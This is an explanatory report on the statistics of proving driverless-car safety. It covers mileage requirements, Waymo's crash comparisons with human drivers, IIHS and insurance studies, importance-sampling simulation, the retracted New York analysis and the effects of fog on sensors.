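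The required distance depends on the confidence level. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the distance rises to about 420 million miles. At 50%, which Kalra and Paddock note the car industry sometimes uses for components, it falls to about 64 million.

The test is also very hard to pass. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have no deaths and pass only 5% of the time. A car twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and even one ten times as safe would fail about one time in four. A death during the test is therefore weak evidence that a car is less safe than a human driver.

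### Why a modest improvement takes billions

Real fleets will have some deaths, and then the analyst has to compare two rates. The difficulty is that a count of rare events varies by chance by roughly its own square root. If a fleet should have 100 deaths, a count of 90 or 110 is quite ordinary. To show that a fleet is 20% safer than people, the gap between the two expected counts has to be clearly larger than that chance variation. The standard formula is

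$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{H-\lambda}\right)^2$$

where $H$ is the human death rate and $\lambda$ the car's. The number 1.645 limits to 5% the risk of declaring an equally dangerous car safer, and 0.842 gives a truly safer car an 80% chance of passing. With $H$ at 1.09 and $\lambda$ at 0.872 per 100 million miles, $n$ comes to about 11 billion miles. Over that distance human drivers would have about 124 deaths and the cars about 99, a gap of 25 when chance alone moves the second count by about 10.

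Kalra and Paddock ran the same sums for commoner events:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed to match it | Miles needed to show a 20% lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

For a 5% improvement in the death rate, the distance is 215 billion miles. The 100-car fleet would need nearly 10,000 years.

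These calculations are simplified because they treat the human death rate as fixed and known. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. It also covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, whose rate Kalra and Paddock put at about 23, while a taxi that keeps to city streets has different risks.

The number of miles needed depends mostly on how safe the car is. The "billions of miles" that people often quote from this work apply only to small improvements over human drivers. A car ten times safer than human drivers would have a better than 90% chance of driving 430 million miles with no more than one death, which is enough to put the upper bound on its death rate at the 2025 human rate.

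### Waymo's miles and the deaths in them

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in five metropolitan areas. If nobody had died in a crash involving one of its cars, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the same as the national rate for 2025. Waymo would then have almost reached RAND's milestone, though only after launching its service. Kalra and Paddock thought it impossible to reach the milestone before launch.

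But people have died in crashes involving Waymos. In San Francisco, a collision of at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo killed one person. Reyes Law, a law firm, gives the date as 19 January 2025. In Arizona in September 2025, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the taxi pulled into a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of a Waymo that had already slowed to about 5 miles per hour, according to Alvarez's *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three.

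The Dallas death came after the June cut-off. If the other two are the only deaths in the 271 million miles, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 6.3, and the upper bound rises to 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the national rate. The best single estimate is 0.74, about a third below the national rate. The death rate alone is therefore compatible with a car that is far safer than human drivers or one that is somewhat worse.

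Even that comparison is biased against driverless cars. The national figure counts each death once and divides by the miles of every vehicle on the road, whereas a driverless fleet's figure includes every death in a crash involving one of its cars. In Waymo's example, two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, but each driver had one crash in 100 miles. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so the choice of method can change a comparison by nearly a factor of two. The right human figure would be the rate at which drivers in the same cities are in fatal crashes. Waymo has published benchmarks of that kind, but it does not report a separate result for deaths because it considers its mileage still too low.

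### Involvement, fault and injury

One response is to count only the crashes that the driverless car caused, which would greatly reduce the count. Understanding AI sorted 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24, somebody hit it from another direction. In two, the Waymo was not hit, and in four, the fault was mixed or unclear.

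Still, a fault count has serious drawbacks as a measure of safety. Human death and injury rates include drivers who did nothing wrong, so a fair comparison that leaves out crashes where the Waymo was blameless must also leave out those where the human driver was, and the data for that are poor. NBC Bay Area notes that federal crash reports for driverless cars don't record blame either. Waymo itself leaves fault out because it considers it a legal question. Good drivers also avoid many crashes that would have been someone else's fault, and a fault count doesn't measure that skill.

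A count of the crashes a car is involved in can also miss harm the car contributes to. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, although that car was not qualified for freeways. It stopped in the right lane, where there was no shoulder. Just over two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which its car isn't touched, because police data don't count untouched vehicles among the human crashes either. That is consistent, but the comparison cannot measure this kind of harm.

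The other response is to count less severe events, which happen often enough to measure. In its June 2025 release notes (Waymo, 2025), Waymo said it was narrowing its main comparison to three outcomes: serious injury or worse, an airbag deployment, and any reported injury. On the streets where Waymo drives, human drivers are in 0.21 crashes per million miles with a serious injury or worse, 1.61 with an airbag deployment and 3.77 with any injury. By the rule of three, a fleet would need about 14 million, 1.9 million and 0.8 million event-free miles, respectively, to show that its rates are no higher.

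By June 2026, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would have a clean record about 15% of the time. The record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that Waymo's cars are better at avoiding serious injuries. The evidence is much stronger for crashes with any injury. Waymo had about 7, while human drivers would have had about 55, and that difference is far too large to be due to chance.

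Each of the outcomes more common than death has a weakness as a measure of safety. Whether a crash counts as an injury crash can depend on whether someone mentions a sore neck, and an empty taxi has nobody inside to hurt. Airbags deploy even in an empty car, but they may not deploy when a car knocks down a pedestrian. Counting every contact brings in many trivial bumps. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reports, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Serious injury is the outcome closest to death, and the count includes deaths, so a system that killed people without injuring many others could not score well on it.

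Jonathan Slotkin and Michael Barnard disagree about how much Waymo has proved, mostly because they look at different outcomes. Slotkin argued in the *New York Times* that Waymo's results after about 100 million miles looked like a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works. Barnard replied, in CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles*, that deaths are so rare that a sample of that size provides almost no evidence about them, and that the miles should also cover more climates and road types. Slotkin seems to be right about injuries and airbag deployments, at least on the streets and in the weather where the cars have driven. Barnard is right that the sample is too small for deaths, but if the cars reduce deaths by anywhere near as much as injuries, proving it should take hundreds of millions of miles rather than billions. That assumption is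 plausible, since driverless cars don't drink or look at their phones, but nobody has yet been able to check it.

### Old miles, new software

All of these calculations assume a constant failure rate. But Waymo changes its software regularly and pools the miles from every release. It argues that splitting the data would leave too little in each part, and that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown so fast. The second point is true. The total was 127 million miles in September 2025, so more than half of the 271 million came after that.

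Between March and June 2026 Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month. Suppose, for illustration, that it released new software monthly and that each release was judged only on its own miles. A month with no serious-injury crashes would put the upper bound on their rate at 0.18 per million miles, just under the human rate of 0.21. A month with no deaths would put the upper bound on the death rate at about 16 times the human rate. Injury crashes would be more useful, because at its average rate to date Waymo would have about 11 in a month, so a release that doubled the rate would probably stand out.

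Waymo's stronger argument is that each release goes through the same approval process, so a good record is evidence that the process works and will probably approve good software again. That is reasonable for small updates but weaker when several things change together. Waymo has begun to put a new vehicle, the Ojai, into service in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix, and the old cars' miles are evidence of its safety only to the extent that the two drive alike. The published comparisons also cover only surface streets. Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere after California's ban, and CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reported that this included Miami. City miles, however many, could not have shown whether the suspension was necessary.

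Miles driven by a software fleet are also not independent, because one fault can affect every car at once, whereas a tired human driver endangers the people nearby. In Wuhan in April 2026, the cars of Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, appeared to shut down together and stopped across the city, some of them on freeways. Several crashes seem to have followed. A fleet could drive hundreds of millions of miles without incident before its first failure of this kind, and the rule of three could not be used to predict it.

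### Accelerated testing

When dangerous situations are too rare on the road, developers can create more of them in a simulator. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This method tests the software against mistakes people make, but it cannot reveal mistakes that only a machine would make, and it does not give a crash rate per mile.

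Importance sampling does give a rate. The method makes dangerous encounters artificially common and then corrects for having done so:

1. Record real traffic, and build a simulator in which other road users behave as they do in the recordings, with the same frequencies.
2. Change those frequencies so that dangerous manoeuvres come up far more often.
3. Run the car through many simulated trips and note each crash.
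4. Give each crash a weight equal to how likely that trip is in real traffic, divided by how likely it was in the altered simulator.
5. Add up the weights and divide by the number of trips.

In symbols, the estimated crash rate per trip is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $N$ is the number of simulated trips, $x_i$ is everything that the other road users do on trip $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if the car crashes on that trip and 0 if it doesn't, $p$ is the probability of those events in normal traffic and $q$ is their probability in the altered simulator.

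If a driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the car crashes in one of every 100 such cut-ins and never otherwise, its true rate is one crash per million trips. A plain simulation would need about 100 million trips to produce 100 crashes. If the altered simulator produces a cut-in on every second trip, 20,000 trips are enough, which makes the test 5,000 times shorter. Each crash is then weighted by the true cut-in rate divided by the simulated one, which is 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002. The weights of 100 crashes add up to 0.02, and dividing by 20,000 trips gives one in a million again.

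Real traffic has too many variables for anyone to choose $q$ by hand. Feng, Sun and colleagues (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023) trained the simulated vehicles to choose when to make a hostile move and which one to make. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of this task because nearly all the training data came from moments when nothing could go wrong. The team discarded those moments, which made up 99.3% of all time steps in that experiment, and trained only on the rest.

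On a simulated two-lane highway, plain simulation needed 190 million short tests to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, while the new method needed about 91,000, roughly 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was about 2,400 times at a busy German roundabout and ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 times across all the experiments. The researchers also tested a real Lincoln running open-source driving software on two test tracks, where it reacted to virtual traffic.

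Some of the same researchers have since turned the method into a proposal for independent testing. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines two tests. The first resembles a driving-licence exam, with set situations such as a car cutting in. The second uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate before large-scale launch. Neither requires access to the car's software, so an outside body could run both on any company's cars. The companion paper tries them on an open-source Level 4 system, so there are no results yet for a commercial taxi.

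### If the simulated road users are wrong

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased in the narrow sense that the accelerated test gives the same answer, on average, as the unaccelerated simulation. Both can be wrong if the simulation does not match real traffic. In the cut-in example, suppose real drivers cut in three times as often as simulated ones and leave less room, so that the car crashes in one cut-in out of 20. The true rate is then 15 crashes per million trips, but the test would still estimate one per million. Running more trips would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate. The weights also cannot account for anything the simulated drivers never do, such as reversing down a slip road.

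*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies biases of this sort in how existing simulations of dangerous driving represent road users' behaviour, vehicle motion and the frequency of each kind of scene. It uses data on real crashes to help build its own scenarios. Liu and colleagues likewise accept that the method needs accurate models of human behaviour.

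The estimate has two further gaps. Liu and colleagues set out to test the decisions of a car whose other systems work properly, so the estimate leaves out failures such as a camera blinded by glare. It also relies on importance sampling, which saves time by concentrating on moments that look dangerous, but they cite a study in which more than 90% of driverless-car crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. If a car sometimes brakes for no reason on an empty street, that failure comes up about as rarely in the simulator as on the road, and a short test will probably miss it.

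The best available check on a simulator is to have it predict how often something common, such as an airbag crash, happens with software already on the road, and then compare the prediction with the actual count. A simulator that gets airbag crashes wrong should not be trusted on deaths. A correct prediction is evidence that the simulator works, but only for that software on those roads, and as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues objected, people may react differently to the next version of the software.

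## How do driverless cars compare with human drivers so far?

The road data that a simulator would have to match come mostly from Waymo, the only American company that publishes its driverless mileage in detail. Waymo's crash rate per mile isn't directly comparable with the human rate, because human drivers and driverless companies report crashes under different rules.

### Two kinds of crash report

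Human crash rates usually come from police records. Drivers generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or does more than a set amount of damage ($1,000 in California and Texas, $300 in Arizona), and many don't report it even then. Teoh and colleagues cite a federal estimate that police never heard about more than half of all American crashes in 2019, and about a third of those with an injury.

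Driverless companies have to report far more than human drivers do. California has required them to report damage of any amount since 2014, and NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order requires companies nationwide to report crashes involving automated driving. Under the original order, companies had to report a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. An amendment in June 2025 moved the threshold closer to the one for police reports.

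The difference is large enough to reverse a result. Of the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 that Teoh and colleagues kept for analysis, 372 involved a Waymo with no driver, or 7.4 per million miles. Police recorded 4.06 crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same areas. At face value, Waymo's cars look almost twice as dangerous as human drivers.

### The Insurance Institute's count

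Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. To make driverless cars and human drivers comparable, they read the reports one by one. They merged duplicates among 1,692 federal records from every company, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped about a quarter because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no real crash had happened, leaving 736.

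For each of the 736 crashes, the researchers read the company's written account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its sides. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but usually not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They judged 159 crashes, or 22%, to be reportable or possibly reportable. Waymo accounted for 89 of these, and 64 of its crashes happened with no driver in the car.

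Waymo supplied its own mileage, about 50 million driverless miles. For human drivers, the researchers used state police records and federal mileage estimates for the urban areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. These cover 901,525 crash involvements over 222 billion miles. Both datasets exclude freeways.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes that injured someone, Waymo's rate was 0.28 per million miles, 81% lower than the human rate of 1.49.

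The obvious weakness is that the researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report, which they acknowledge is subjective. Their judgement would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. For Waymo to match the human rate, about 203 of its 372 crashes would have to be reportable, so the researchers would have had to dismiss about 139 by mistake. They also counted every "maybe" as reportable, which raised Waymo's rate. Only 25 of the 64 crashes they counted were definite, and counting those alone would put Waymo's rate 88% below that of human drivers.

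As a check, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement in each report and found them in 68% of the crashes they had called reportable, 42% of those they were unsure about and 16% of those they had dismissed. If that 16% holds for Waymo, adding all of those dismissed crashes back in would bring its total to about 113, still 44% below the human rate.

### City by city

The overall human rate is a weighted average of four cities, and the weights are not Waymo's. Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles in the study but only 10% of Waymo's. San Francisco, where police record the fewest crashes per mile, accounts for 12% of the human miles and 32% of Waymo's. A benchmark built on the human mix could therefore flatter Waymo. Applying each city's human rate to Waymo's own share of miles there gives

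$$0.565 \times 4.63 + 0.321 \times 2.40 + 0.103 \times 4.01 + 0.011 \times 3.48 \approx 3.84$$

crashes per million miles for Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin in that order. Waymo's 1.28 is 67% below this, so the mix of cities makes almost no difference. Matching the years as well as the cities gives 69%.

The cities differ, as the table shows. The table's last column comes from Waymo's own analysis, which uses a different method and runs to June 2026.

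| City | Waymo crashes in the IIHS count | Police-reportable crashes (IIHS) | Injury crashes (IIHS) | Injury crashes (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 76% lower | 81% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 35% lower | 76% lower | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 71% lower | 77% lower | 65% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3% higher | None recorded | 84% lower |
| Atlanta | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | 87% lower |
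| All | 64 | 68% lower | 81% lower | 82% lower |

The Austin figure means very little because it is based on two crashes. Waymo drove 555,000 miles there, and human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 crashes over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below the human rate.

In San Francisco, Waymo had 25 crashes where the human rate predicts 38. This result differs from those in the other cities probably in part because, as Waymo notes, California's police records systematically miss crashes that only damage property. The institute's numbers fit that explanation. In the San Francisco area, 53% of the human crash involvements in police files included an injury or death, against 29% in Phoenix, though Arizona's lower damage threshold also pulls its share down. Injury crashes are less affected by this problem, and for them San Francisco looks much like Phoenix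 and Los Angeles, though Waymo had only five, seven and two such crashes in the three cities, respectively.

The other likely cause is geography. The institute's San Francisco area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove mainly in the city, where streets are denser and crashes more frequent.

### Waymo's own comparison

Over 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, Waymo's cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo estimates that human drivers on the same streets would have had about 58, which makes the reduction 95%. Its cars also had 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment and 82% fewer with any reported injury (about 180 injury crashes instead of roughly 1,020).

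The human benchmark takes three steps to build:

1. Take police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates.
2. Weight the crash rates of small areas within each county by how much Waymo drives in each, so that a busy downtown counts for more if the taxis spend more time there.
3. For injury crashes only, raise the human rate to allow for the 32% that police never hear about.

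The weighting greatly changes the human benchmark in some places. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the institute's is 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and most of the rest probably comes from which streets each study counts. Waymo's benchmark better matches where its cars drive, but a reader who distrusts the adjustment can use the institute's instead. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco is still 47% below that, even though Waymo counts minor injuries that the institute would have dismissed.

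Waymo's researchers set out the method in a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, which sorted crashes over the first 56.7 million miles into eleven types. They found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Waymo (2025) also reports reductions in injury crashes of 92% for pedestrians, 82% for cyclists, 82% for motorcyclists and 96% for vehicles meeting at intersections. With nearly five times the mileage, the reductions are now 93%, 86%, 82% and 96%, respectively. The later totals include the earlier miles, so they are not an independent test, but the reductions would have shrunk if the fleet had been getting worse as it grew.

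Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, said the consistency across cities strengthens the conclusions, in a comment that Waymo (2026) published with an earlier update. Peer review and outside comment test the method, but neither involves auditing the mileage.

### Insurance claims

Swiss Re, a large reinsurance company, worked with Waymo on a comparison that uses insurance claims instead of police records. Its researchers counted third-party liability claims, which other people make against the insurer of a vehicle they hold responsible. They compared Waymo's claims with those against human drivers, adjusting for the zip codes where the cars drove. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. A second study, over 25 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily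 injury claims.

Unlike the crash counts, liability claims take fault into account. If a speeding driver hits a stationary Waymo from behind, the crash goes into Waymo's total in the police comparison, but the claim normally goes to the other driver's insurer. The study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety equipment. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so the age of the average American car does not explain the gap. However, outsiders have little access to insurance data, so they can't easily repeat the work.

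### The crashes that remain

Waymo's cars have avoided some kinds of crash much better than other kinds. The counts below cover crashes with any reported injury, to June 2026.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
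| Side contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Secondary crash, following an earlier one | 55 | 23 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Rear-end collisions make up about 17% of human drivers' crashes and nearly half of Waymo's. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined who hits whom by comparing the mix of crash types in federal reports of driverless-car crashes with the mix in a national sample of police-reported human crashes. This method doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every company, but it cannot show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

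Two differences held under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried. First, crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. The same was true of single-vehicle crashes under most definitions. Second, in rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle struck them, whereas human drivers are by definition the striking party as often as the struck one.

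That ratio allows a rough estimate. If human drivers would have had 169 rear-end injury crashes over Waymo's miles, they would have been struck in about 85 of them. Waymo had 88 such crashes, and if another vehicle struck its car in eight out of nine, that is about 78. By this estimate, Waymo's cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead, but other drivers still run into them about as often as they run into each other. Teoh and colleagues found a 40% lower rate of other vehicles hitting a Waymo from behind in two-vehicle crashes, but with only 13 cases the confidence interval just includes no difference.

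Neither set of figures shows that Waymo's cars are hit from behind at a higher rate than human-driven cars. Their rate should be higher if driverless cars caused many of these crashes by braking abruptly, as critics sometimes suspect. In Understanding AI's review of serious Waymo crashes, 24 of the 48 hits from behind happened while the car was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, and 13 while it was moving. When the car did contribute to a crash, its mistake was nearly always too much caution, such as stopping in a bad place.

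The comparison is least certain for cyclists. Waymo's figures show 86% fewer cyclist injury crashes than for human drivers, but Teoh and colleagues found a slightly higher rate of cyclist crashes. Their estimate was based on only three crashes, with a confidence interval from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high. Companies also have to report very minor contacts with cyclists that would seldom be reported to the police if a person were driving.

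Jang's method may matter more in future than its first results. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every report by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow. Jang had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sort the narratives instead. Where the federal files contain an answer to check against, it got the crash type right 74% of the time. It also tended to follow the company's version of events. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as such in only seven of them, so Jang used the contact data to determine which vehicle struck the other. The same company-written accounts could sway human readers in the same way.

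### Can the data be trusted, and is the benchmark fair?

Every crash rate in this section depends on mileage that Waymo reports voluntarily, and no federal rule requires it. Waymo's injury rate would equal the human benchmark only if its cars had driven about 48 million miles instead of the reported 271 million, a more than fivefold overstatement. A smaller overstatement would shrink Waymo's advantage but not remove it.

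Crash reports also come from the companies, and Cruise failed to report one crash fully. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and NHTSA later imposed a consent order over the incomplete report. Serious crashes are hard for Waymo to hide because they leave police reports, which the company requests and uses to classify injuries. Minor crashes would be easier to leave out, but Waymo's advantage over human drivers is also smaller for those.

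Correcting for unreported human crashes increases Waymo's advantage, and the national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported may not fit every city. Without the correction, the human injury rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage falls from 82% to about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments, where its advantage is 82%, or for serious injuries, where it is 95%.

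Empty cars are a bigger problem because they have nobody inside to hurt. They made up 31 of the 64 Waymos in the institute's count. Of those 31 crashes, 81% only damaged property, compared with 55% of those with passengers aboard. If all 64 cars had been occupied, with the same injury rate as the occupied ones, the number with a known or possible injury would have been about 40% higher, and the advantage in injury crashes would have been roughly 74% instead of 81%. Jang made a similar comparison and found that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. Neither adjustment is exact, because occupied taxis may also drive on different kinds of roads at different hours.

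The number of people in a car doesn't affect the count of airbag crashes, though, and Waymo points out that these are down by as much as injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues add that exposing fewer people to injury may be a real benefit, provided that driverless taxis don't add too much traffic.

The benchmark also includes people who are drunk, tired, speeding or looking at a phone. Critics argue that a machine should have to beat a competent driver instead. Waymo responds that comparing with all drivers measures the change from the way people drive now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated from public data. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, but caution that a system isn't "safe" just because it has a lower crash rate than people.

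Based on the published figures, attentive drivers would need 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver to match Waymo. Removing every crash that involved a drunk or distracted driver would achieve some of that reduction, but probably not all of it, because attentive people also misjudge gaps and fail to see cyclists, and careless drivers hit careful ones.

Differences in road type are harder to account for. In the institute's study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage data by speed limit, so they could not tell how much of the difference in crash rates comes from Waymo driving on slower streets. Waymo's location weighting should capture some of this effect, but it does not compare individual roads.

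### The New York dispute

The choice of benchmark became a public argument in July 2026. Driverless taxis would mostly replace professional drivers, so the Sam Schwartz Transportation Research Program at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York City's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* reported that Waymo had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile than the city's for-hire vehicles, but 1.5 times their rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, relayed the finding, and an editor's note on the article now records its retraction.

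Waymo's rate came from three crashes in about 220 million miles, and the for-hire fleet's rate from 16 in 1.75 billion. One of the three was the San Francisco pile-up of January 2025, in which a person drove a Tesla at 98 miles per hour into a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo (Miller, 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*). With so few crashes, the report's confidence intervals for the two fleets overlapped.

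A worse problem was that the report's figures used different definitions of serious injury. In an opinion article published before the retraction, City Journal explained that the figure for all New York drivers used a broad definition that includes fractures and concussions. The figure for professional drivers came from the city's taxi regulator, which counts only "critical" injuries, those that threaten life or are likely to cause long-term impairment. Across all the city's vehicles, there were about 13 crashes with a death or serious injury for every fatal one. For professional drivers the ratio was 16 to 15, which would mean that they hardly ever seriously hurt anyone without also killing someone.

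If professional drivers had the citywide ratio, they would have had about 190 such crashes instead of 16, and Waymo's rate would be about an eighth of theirs. This estimate assumes that ratio without measuring it, but the researchers accepted the underlying criticism and withdrew the analysis. *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026) reports the revised finding that Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes than the city's for-hire vehicles and 87% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Sam Schwartz, a former city traffic commissioner who leads the programme, told Nessen that he expects driverless cars to eventually prove clearly safer than professional drivers.

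The revised figures also call for some caution. They compare Waymo's driving in places such as Phoenix and San Francisco with taxi driving in New York, where speed limits are lower and streets are different. When the original finding went against Waymo, a company spokesman warned against applying Waymo's results in one place to another, and the warning applies equally to the revised finding, which favours the company. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's preliminary record "encouraging" but still asks regulators to require comparisons with professional drivers. The request is sensible, since Waymo says that no public source gives both crashes and miles for such drivers across the range of outcomes it studies, and a city that licenses taxis is well placed to collect that data.

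### Tesla and the other companies

The evidence that driverless cars crash less often than human drivers covers only Waymo. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) criticises enthusiasts who expect cars from Waymo, Tesla and Zoox alike to transform road safety.

Crash records differ between companies. In the institute's data, 35% of Cruise's reported crashes were serious enough for a police report, compared with 18% of Waymo's. The researchers judged Cruise's car a likely or possible main contributor in nine of its 41 reportable driverless crashes, and Waymo's in ten of 64. They could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because they had no mileage for it. However, 32 of the 41 crashes happened in San Francisco, and Cruise would have needed to drive about 13 million miles there to match the area's human rate. Waymo drove 2.5 million miles in the city in 2023,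 the year of nearly all Cruise's crashes. This only hints that Cruise crashed more often than human drivers, because the human rate for that area is probably an underestimate, for the reasons given above.

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, after the institute's data end, and at first an employee supervised from the front passenger seat. Its record is much smaller than Waymo's, and Tesla has redacted part of it. Redaction is common throughout the federal files. Nearly every narrative that Teoh and colleagues read had something removed, and a few were blank. Without the narrative, a reader can't judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and may be unable to tell a car that was hit while waiting at a light from one that turned into traffic. Nobody can work out a crash rate for the software alone without mileage that separates supervised from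 driverless operation.

Even if Tesla published all its data, small numbers would limit any conclusion. To show that it was no worse than human drivers on Waymo's streets, a new fleet would need to drive 0.8 million miles without an injury crash, by the rule of three, or about 1.3 million miles with one. The low-visibility crashes that NHTSA investigated can't replace this evidence, because those cars had supervising drivers.

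Waymo's results can't substitute for the missing results from other companies. A crash rate depends on the sensors, software, release checks, streets and hours of operation, and Tesla differs from Waymo on nearly all of these. Waymo has shown that one automated driving system can have far fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the surface streets of several American cities. That makes it more plausible that another company could do the same, but each would have to show it with crash data from its own cars.

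David Harkey, president of IIHS, said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage by month and place, separating driverless from supervised miles. They also want NHTSA to bar companies from redacting entire narratives and to record injuries on the scale police use, so that researchers can compare any company with human drivers without reading hundreds of reports by hand.

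## How much does performance change with weather, light and place?

Mileage broken down by month and place would still not separate miles driven on wet nights from those driven on dry afternoons. A city's crash rate averages over all conditions, so it can be low even if the rate in fog or snow is high.

### Fog and rain

Fog droplets scatter light out of the path between an object and a sensor. The share of light that gets through a distance $d$ is

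$$T = e^{-\sigma d}, \qquad \sigma \approx \frac{3}{V}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how strongly the fog scatters light and $V$ is the visibility, which meteorologists define as the distance at which a dark object keeps only 5% of its contrast against the sky. (The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, as in the rule of three.)

If fog cuts visibility to 100 metres and a pedestrian is 50 metres ahead, a camera gets $e^{-1.5}$, or about 22%, of the contrast it would have in clear air. Lidar does worse because its pulse crosses the fog twice, so only $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, of the usual signal comes back. Droplets close to the car also reflect part of each pulse, and the software has to distinguish those returns from real objects. Radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so they pass through almost unaffected. But radar gives a coarse picture, so it can detect something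 moving at walking pace 50 metres away without showing clearly what it is.

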